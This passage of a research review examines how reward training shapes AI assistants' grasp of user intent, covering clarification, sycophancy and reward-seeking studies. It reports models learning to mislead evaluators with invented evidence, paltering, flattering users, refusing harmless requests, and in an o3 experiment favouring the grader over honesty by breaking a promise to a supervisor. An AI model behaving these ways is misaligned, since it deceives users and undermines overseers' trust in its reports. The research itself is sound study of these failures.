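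More reasoning does not seem to make models more likely to ask. In a test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues with ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. The researchers think it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it needed more information.

There is also good evidence that models are bad at judging when to ask. GPT-3.5 asked in the wrong places when told to ask more, and many of the questions models asked in Drift-Bench++ were poorly targeted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wrote a program that makes a language model list the user's possible intentions, estimate how much each question would improve the result, and ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, Llama 3.1 70B with this program satisfied about half of the user's preferences. It nearly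 matched a version that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

The most likely reason that models ask so few questions by default is that they have little incentive to. Correcting the incentive alone would probably produce many unhelpful questions, because models also need to judge which missing details matter. A model that loses track of what the user has already said or could know will judge this poorly and ask about the wrong things.

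### When guessing is the better choice

Most requests are clear enough, and an assistant that checked every detail would be tiresome. A guess immediately gives the user something to work with. Someone who doesn't yet know what they want may also find it easier to react to a draft than to answer questions about one. Shaikh and colleagues warned in 2023 that questions can also lead people to reveal private information. In the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the program relied more on corrections when simulated users could easily give them, because asking first often added no benefit.

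It is less clear that questions annoy people. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. This group felt better understood and was more satisfied, and only 17% found the questions an effort. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) cites an earlier study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when the results were no better. But Zheng and colleagues had selected the questions for their usefulness and paid the participants, so people may be less patient with an irrelevant third question.

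The same experiment also found a drawback to asking questions. Some of the answers contained a planted mistake, such as a smart lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and they spent less time reading. They were most likely to accept a mistake in a part of the answer that the questions had covered. Being asked about installation, for example, may have made people feel that the assistant had taken care of everything related to it.

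The case for guessing depends on users noticing and correcting wrong guesses. This is easy when the assistant says "It's in your bag, if you mean your work phone", which answers at once and shows the assumption. Users may not be able to do it with a long report on an unfamiliar subject. They may also be less willing to correct an AI. A 2016 study cited by Poelitz and colleagues found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to one. When a mistake would be hard to spot or undo, the assistant should ask first.

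## When training serves the rater's approval over the user's purpose

Mistakes that a user would find hard to spot are usually hard for a rater to spot too. A rater comparing replies to "Have you seen my phone?" can see that "It's in your bag" is more useful than "Yes", but can't check whether the phone is there. The rater will probably prefer that reply even if the phone is somewhere else, and the reward model will learn to score such replies highly.

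As with Nguyen's recipe, the problem only becomes clear when someone acts on the reply. When the reply raters prefer isn't the most useful one, training still favours it, unless developers collect feedback after users have acted. Training discourages clarifying questions in a similar way.

A model that is good at predicting what people will believe could use that ability to win a rater's approval, for example by offering evidence that the rater will find convincing and won't check. But a model can learn to do this without a plan, or even theory of mind, because training makes any high-scoring kind of reply more common.

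### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. They used two small, now old models: Llama 2 7B for answering questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

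The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies. The other learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments like those in the task. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

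Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
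| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged its programs more often than if they had guessed at random. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

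Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full test set.

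When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from rewarding something other than correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Only the two question-answering results are evidence about human feedback training, because the programming reward was an automatic check. Evaluators had three minutes, and hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens carefully in that time, so the results don't show that the same arguments would fool a rater who had an hour. But raters often work quickly in practice. The experiments don't show that the models had any representation of what evaluators believed. Arguments that sound right could have become more common simply because they earned more reward.

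### Misleading people with true statements

A reply can also mislead without containing anything false, which is called paltering. In one example, an assistant recommends an investment by saying, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", but leaves out the high risks. A user who assumes that the assistant is following Grice's maxim of quantity will conclude that there are no serious risks. Paltering misleads through implicature, much as the defendant did when he mentioned taking his mother to the hospital.

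Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Their main test was a simulated marketplace, where the assistant had some or all of the details of each product but the shopper saw only the price. They also used 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and a set of political questions. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled four kinds of misleading language in the replies. The table shows the increase in each kind after training, in percentage points.

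| Kind of language | Marketplace | 100 kinds of assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Claims without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Vague qualifiers ("may help in some cases") | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The rise of 57.8 points is a poor guide to what RLHF does in general. The trained models and the marketplace came from the same earlier project, and an assistant has unusually good opportunities to mislead when only the seller knows the products. The effect elsewhere was in the same direction but much smaller.

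False claims also became more common in the marketplace. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 84.5%.

To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability of its answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated

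BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, y is 1 if the model tells the shopper the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. BI, which the researchers call the Bullshit Index, is close to 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs and close to 1 when they are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score close to 0, because its claims would reliably be the opposite of its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that after training the model could still tell what was true but was less committed to reporting it.

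Paltering also did more damage after training. The researchers estimated how much worse evaluators' purchases turned out when a reply contained each kind of misleading language. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss associated with claims without evidence stayed a little over 0.5.

The labels are rough. People asked to identify these kinds of language hardly agreed, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. O3-mini matched the majority's judgement 70 to 90% of the time. Paltering is especially hard to label because the definition requires an intention to mislead, and a reader can't tell from a reply why it leaves out a risk.

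### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when they need a correction or an honest opinion. A common explanation is that raters like replies that agree with the user, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

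However, agreeing with the user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The researchers had a Gemini model rate how far the replies in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

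| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user is right. The main exception is the large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, which may be related to who did the rating. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to imagine they had written the requests. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the message and rates the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

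If that is right, users may be the worst judges of a reply that tells them they are wrong, even though they know best what they meant. The evidence is thin, though, because the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the replies. Across all claims, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Training can magnify a small bias towards agreement just as it can magnify one against clarifying questions. Suppose the user has made a mistake, and the model agrees with it with probability p before reward training. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, training changes this probability by

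p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the replies that agree with the mistake, and m₀ is the same average over the replies that don't. Z is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction, and β is 0.5, a model that agreed with the mistake 10% of the time before training will agree 45% of the time afterward. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will reach 7%. A model that already assigns high probability to the correction is therefore fairly well protected. However, exp(reward/β) gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make m₁ larger even if corrections score better on average.

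The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had a higher average score than the corrections on about 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers took several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

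Shapira and colleagues see this as support for replacing human judgements with explicit rules or oversight by other models. But an AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the supportiveness guide rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony guide favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

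They then used these guides to train Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. The rate was higher for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. With randomly chosen values, the rate rose for some and fell for others.

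### Sycophancy before and after training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). They found two kinds of sycophancy that arise at different points in training.

The first is giving weight to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Base models already did this. They also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a stranger's when the stranger was described as usually wrong, which is sensible if the model has no better evidence.

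Counting changed answers can give a misleading picture of this behaviour. Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead, which is how much more probable it finds its own answer than the suggested one, on a logarithmic scale. The effect of a suggestion is then

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model adopts the suggested answer only if the suggestion's effect is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Instruction tuning and later training made these leads much larger, so trained models changed their answers less often than base models, even when the suggestion had just as large an effect. Their greater confidence didn't make them better at weighing what the user said.

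The second kind is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but every further-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and even gave up between 6 and 52% of the fifth they had held most firmly, depending on the model.

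Instruction tuning, which doesn't compare pairs of replies, can also teach a model to back down, and preference training can then weaken or strengthen the habit. In the Tülu 3 models, the habit was strongest after instruction tuning, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

A user's objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, since the user may know something the model doesn't. A model that treated it as evidence would give up its guesses more readily than its firmest answers. When the user named a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time, and the released Mistral and Llama models almost always did. Qwen2.5, by contrast, gave up about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all of its weakest.

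### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

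A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new signal.

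The same preference for agreeable replies also made the problem harder to catch. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it was adding such tests.

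### How sycophantic are newer models?

The most detailed recent comparison is another part of the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement and tried them on 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so current training methods do not inevitably produce sycophancy. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

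Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. The models apparently detected what users wanted to hear and judged the claims differently as a result.

Models also agreed inappropriately more often when they knew more about the user. Many assistants store a profile of each user and add it to the conversation. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the cause wasn't just the extra text. A profile meant to help models work out what the user needs also helped them work out what the user would like to hear.

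The messages were written to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier looked for a willingness to push back, among other things, and it is often unclear how much an assistant should push back on someone's faith. When the topic is a relationship, the assistant usually gets only one side of the story, which makes it easy to agree too readily.

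### Refusing harmless requests

Training can also reward replies that look safe. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen process wants to close a program. If raters mark down answers to violent-sounding requests, and the reward model hasn't learned to tell such requests from ordinary computing questions, a refusal may score well even though it doesn't help the user.

A misreading is not the only possible reason for such a refusal. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, h the damage done by answering a harmful one, and b the benefit of answering a harmless one. Refusing is better when

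q · h > (1 − q) · b

If the possible damage is 100 times the benefit, refusing is better once the chance of harm passes about 1%. An assistant that follows this rule will refuse many harmless requests, even if it estimates the risk correctly. In the laptop example, the chance of harm is practically zero, so a refusal would mean that the model had estimated the risk from the word "kill" rather than from what the user meant.

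Some current refusals are deliberate in this way. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. The generally available one, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. These safeguards could stop some legitimate work, but we can't infer from them how often current models still refuse a request just because it contains an alarming word.

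### When the grader and the user want different things

In all these cases, a model might have picked up habits that happen to score well. It might also go further and try to work out what the grader, the process that scores its replies, will reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

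Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. According to these, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. For a style f, the measure is

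grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards it and users don't want it − rate of f when users want it and the grader rewards the opposite

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The documents have to cover what both the grader and the user want, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume users want the same thing and follow the grader's preference to help them.

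The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more often, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some longer tasks.

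The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes in detail a further experiment that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. Here the conflict was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
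|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version became far more honest when it believed the grader rewards honesty. Believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it less honest than usual, since the 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents.

The method may overstate how much a model favours the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader. A constant bias of this kind would not explain why the gap grew during training, and the researchers found no other good explanation for the growth, such as later versions learning more from the documents.

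The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code scorer, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model put its grader ahead of its users, but it doesn't show whether human feedback training has the same effect.

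## Repairs to behaviour and how far they reach

Some repairs for models that misunderstand users change the input, for example by adding a reminder to the prompt. Others change the model's weights, usually by rewarding something other than a rater's first impression. Several work well on the tasks their designers had in mind. How well they work on other tasks depends on what the model learned, which can't be determined from a higher score on those original tasks alone.

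### Reminders, examples and temporary training

Saxena and colleagues compared repairs for the gap in SimpleToM, where a model correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould but fails to predict that she will pay for the chips. Their October 2026 study covers three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-oss 20B. Llama had the widest gap, correctly identifying what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicting what they would do only 28.9% of the time.

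A reminder put the character's mental state into the prompt. A worked example gave the model another question from the same family of scenarios, with the correct answer. Temporary training used the same example to adjust a small set of extra weights, usually in three steps, so that the right answer became more probable than the wrong one. The researchers reset these weights before each new test item.

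| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Temporary training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Worked example | 66.0% |
| Reminder and temporary training | 69.7% |

The reminder accounts for most of the best result. Adding temporary training to it raised the three models' overall scores on the benchmark by only 1.3 to 5.5 points. The questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%, and Llama started well below that. Its 63.2% may come more from losing a strong bias towards the wrong answer than from reasoning reliably about Mary.

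The worked example lowered Llama's accuracy at judging whether the character's behaviour was reasonable, from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to keep track of Mary's knowledge, both scores should have risen. Llama may have learned something narrower, such as which kind of answer tends to be right. GPT-oss did best with examples from other families of scenarios, which raised its judgement score from 3.1% without help to 42.2%. Saxena and colleagues caution that this result doesn't distinguish better reasoning from a change in the model's bias toward certain answers.

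No repair was best in every case. Worked examples lowered Qwen's overall score on SimpleToM from 69.4% to 62.4% but raised its score from 40.5% to 60.4% on OpenToM, a benchmark about characters who know different things.

A reminder also depends on someone knowing which belief matters. The researchers know this in SimpleToM, but in a real conversation, working it out is often the hard part. Even complete information may not be enough. Saxena and colleagues gave the models tables of every character's mental states for DynToM, which asks how those states change from scene to scene. Qwen still answered just 42.2% correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%. Each question had seven or eight options, so GPT-oss scored close to chance.

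### Prompts that point to the implied meaning

A prompt can also tell the model to look for an implied meaning without saying what it is. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied whether making the implied intent explicit leads to replies that people prefer. They sorted indirect messages into three classes. "Will it rain tomorrow?" is information-seeking, since the person may want help planning the day. "I don't know how to start this assignment" is direction-seeking, because it implicitly asks for guidance. "That was surprisingly fun" is expressive and calls for a response to a feeling.

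People rated replies written with the implicature-aware prompt as more relevant and higher in quality than replies written without it. These raters had not seen the two versions side by side, so Hota and Jokinen showed selected pairs to a new group, who also chose the implicature-aware reply more often.

The prompt included broader guidance on how to respond, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with implicature. Hota and Jokinen present the prompt as a way to improve interaction, not as a pure measure of what the models understand. The researchers also wrote the messages themselves. The participants' ratings are good evidence that the replies seemed to fit those messages, but they can't show whether the replies would have helped someone with a real assignment start it.

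Other prompts tell the model to ask for clarification. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this on requests that go wrong because the user misjudges what the assistant knows. In the paper's example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, and the customer has to pay overdraft fees.

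The experiment used planning puzzles in five domains, such as stacking blocks or directing satellites. Each model received the stated goals and the plan the user expected, and had to work out the unstated goals. In its best domain, Qwen3.5 27B found 75% of the hidden goals, and in 56% of the puzzles it found all of them without adding any wrong ones. No model asked a question without being told to, but this is weak evidence that models tend not to ask, because the prompt told them to name the goals. When a second prompt told the models to question a simulated user first, they did much better in some domains.

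Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions led it to ask them in the wrong places, so a useful prompt also has to help the model choose its questions. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a method that keeps a running list of the information still missing from a request to turn a business problem into mathematics. For example, a user might ask for delivery routes without saying whether couriers must return to the depot. Each possibility leads to a different problem, so an agent that assumes a round trip without telling the user may solve the wrong one. Ge and colleagues found that strong agents often made such assumptions, or said they were ready when important facts were still missing.

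Their method first searches for gaps that could change the mathematics, updates its list of gaps as the user replies, and then decides whether to ask or stop. They tested it on 100 requests with 178 facts removed. With multiple-choice questions, it recovered the missing facts much more completely than the alternatives, but with open questions it was only about as good as strong earlier methods. Some of its success may therefore come from the answer options, which can help a user notice and settle something they had not thought about.

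### Rewarding what happens next

Rewards can also depend on what happens after a reply. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes a 2024 method of modelling future conversation turns, in which several simulated users interpret the same ambiguous question differently. Training favours the clarifying question that best helps the model serve each of them.

For example, two simulated users attach the same two reports and ask for a summary of "the report", but one wants the first and the other wants the second. If a right summary scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that guesses the first report averages 0.5 across the two users. Asking which report they mean raises the average to 1, minus any penalty for the extra turn.

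CollabLLM applies the same idea to longer conversations. It simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards the model for a mixture of task performance, efficiency and engagement. The mixture matters because a model rewarded only for engagement could learn to flatter people.

*Learning to Clarify* itself, a 2026 study of image generation, trains a model to use a limited number of questions well. The researchers start with a very detailed description of an image and split it into separate details. They hide some of these, favouring the important ones, and turn the rest into an ordinary request. A simulated user who knows the full description answers the model's questions but volunteers nothing, and may run out of patience. The model then writes a description of the image, and its reward is the share of the hidden details it recovered:

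reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details. The weight wᵢ is the importance of a detail, and cᵢ is 1 if the final description gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a request for a picture of a family at breakfast leaves out an oak table with weight 0.9 and a plate of pancakes with weight 0.3. A model that asks about the table and misses the pancakes scores 0.9/1.2, or 0.75, while one that asks only about the pancakes scores 0.25. Ranking the table above the pancakes is right for a furniture advertisement, and models lacked this kind of judgement in Drift-Bench++. In practice, giving every detail the same weight produced almost the same results.

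The researchers trained Qwen3 8B in this way and tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. People using the trained model got significantly closer to a reference image than people using the original model, with fewer questions and in less time. The improvement came from better interaction rather than better guesses. Participants wrote their own requests and stopped when they liked, so the model had learned more than the habits of its simulated users.

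The task still resembles training in important ways. Participants had a reference image, whereas many users discover what they want only when they see a draft. Every training request also lacked at least one detail. The model could learn when to stop asking, but it was never trained on a request that was complete from the start.

Feedback can come later still, after the user has acted on the reply. Suppose a user asks where their phone is and the model doesn't know. It can say the phone is in the bag, which would be right 30% of the time, or admit that it doesn't know and suggest retracing the user's steps. A rater who can't check might give the confident reply 1 and the honest one 0.5. If the rating comes after the user has looked in the bag, and a wrong location scores zero, the confident reply averages only 0.3. The honest reply then scores higher, provided it still gets 0.5.

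Collecting feedback after users have acted on an answer addresses the cause of the misleading answers that Wen and colleagues studied. In that study, rewarding correctness instead of approval made models more accurate. Such feedback could also cover requests where no program can check success, such as advice on a difficult conversation with a colleague. But it is slow, and most outcomes never reach the developer. Simulating outcomes is faster, but the simulator needs the relevant facts about the user's situation, such as where the phone is. Users can also stay mistaken long after acting. Someone who bought an unsuitable investment because the assistant left out the risks might be pleased with it for years.

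### Training on questions about beliefs

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train theory of mind directly. Questions about beliefs usually have a known answer, so a program can reward the model for getting them right, as it does with mathematics. But the tests contain shortcuts, which the model may learn instead. In SimpleToM, a model could earn full reward by answering "no" to every awareness question and predicting that people will carry on as normal. New stories of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the shortcut would work on them too.

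Tests on unfamiliar tasks therefore have to change more than the names and objects. They could include characters who do know about the mould, require a free reply instead of a choice, or use a real request that depends on what the user has seen. If training on stories improved only a model's answers about stories, it would do little to make the model a better assistant.

The temporary training by Saxena and colleagues shows how narrow such gains can be, although it isn't reinforcement learning. They compared training on answered questions with training on the story text alone. On Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs nested several levels deep, training on answered questions raised Llama's score from 41.4% to 54.4%, while training on the text alone made no difference. The same procedure did not improve Qwen's Hi-ToM score, and it added no more than one point for any of the three models on OpenToM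 or DynToM.

Even the 13-point gain for Llama is hard to interpret. The answered questions came from the same group of stories as the test question, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have supplied relevant facts. For example, knowing where Anne thinks an object is can narrow down where Sally thinks Anne will look. The researchers also reset the weights each time, so the result can't show whether lasting training would help with unfamiliar problems.

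### Why equal scores can hide different procedures

Every repair that works through reward has the same difficulty, because training scores only what a model writes. A model might reply well because it infers the user's aim, responds to a familiar phrase, or predicts what the grader wants. If all three produce the same replies during training, they earn the same score, and the replies may differ only when the situation changes. Højmark and colleagues give a well-known video game example in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to run right instead.

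The question "Have you seen my phone?" shows how the procedures could come apart:

| Procedure | The phone is in the user's bag | The user is showing off a new phone | The model doesn't know, and the grader can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the user's aim | "It's in your bag." | Admires the phone | Says it doesn't know |
| Respond to "Have you seen my…" | "It's in your bag." | Names a place | Names a likely place |
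| Predict what the grader wants | "It's in your bag." | Admires the phone, if that scores well | Names a place with confidence |

If training contained only the first situation, perfect scores would not show which procedure the model had learned.

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the argument more exact. It concerns group relative policy optimisation, which compares a model's replies to the same prompt. Let π be the share of replies that show some behaviour, and let g be how far their rewards lie above those of the other replies, measured in standard deviations. Replies with the behaviour then beat the group's average by g(1 − π), and the others fall short of it by gπ. Each reply pushes the model towards itself in proportion to this difference. Weighting the two pushes by how common each kind of reply is, and subtracting one from the other, gives the rate at which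 the log-odds L of the behaviour change:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If two procedures earn equal rewards, g is zero, and so is the rate. Reward then doesn't shift the model from one procedure to the other, and the outcome depends on which was more common beforehand and on side effects of the rest of training.

Under the formula, with the same advantage g, a behaviour that starts in 1% of replies takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. The Beam developers fitted the constant to a single training run and used the formula to predict how much their model would gain on different principles. The model's behaviour after instruction tuning helped them predict these gains, but reinforcement learning could still change that behaviour dramatically. Their predictions were better when they also considered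 which behaviours the reward favoured.

The formula was derived for behaviours that appear in replies. Procedures inside a network are harder to count, and a model may mix them, for example by using familiar phrases to guess the user's aim and then checking the guess against the conversation. The argument from equal scores still holds if a model does this, but there may be no single answer to which procedure it uses.

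### What varied training favours

One counterargument is that training with reward may only need to teach a model to use information it already has about the sender's intention. Kwon's probes could detect that intention in base models. The gains that Saxena and colleagues got from reminders fit this view but don't prove it.

A head start from pretraining favours genuine inference over the alternatives only if they lack one. Pretraining also teaches models many stock phrases and their usual answers, and the text presumably includes plenty of discussion about how people grade AI systems. All three procedures may therefore be available before reward training begins.

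Another reply relies on varied training data. If "Have you seen my…" always means that the user wants a location, a model loses no reward by responding to the phrase alone. Once the data also include people who are showing off, joking or accusing a flatmate of theft, a model that relies on the phrase loses reward. In the formula, variety gives inference a positive g over surface cues. This is a good reason to train on many kinds of request, especially requests where the same words serve different aims.

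Varying the training environments does much less against a model that predicts what the grader will reward, because the grader sets the score in every environment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

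Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 batches. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in every batch. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the same trick can earn reward in only ten batches, while working out what the grader wants can still earn reward in all 1,000.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, presents a similar hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, as long as the training is diverse enough. The diversity required roughly follows a power law in how rare the reasoning was at the start. This outcome follows from the model's assumptions, but the model can't show how often real training meets them.

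Inferring the user's aim also works across environments, so variety should favour both it and reward-seeking over local tricks. Both strategies earn the same when the grader rewards what users want. But if the grader makes mistakes, as it does with confident answers that nobody can check, a model that predicts the grader's judgements will do better. Adding varied tasks with a careless grader could therefore strengthen reward-seeking instead of inferring the user's aim, while a more accurate grader would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking.

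Experiments on real models have produced different results on how readily this happens. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 followed the grader more, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Others can check this result because Olmo 3 is an open model, with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The study was a training course project on one model, and Olmo 3's training run might have been too small or too short to produce the effect. Still, the result is evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model put its grader first.

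### Tests that could tell the procedures apart

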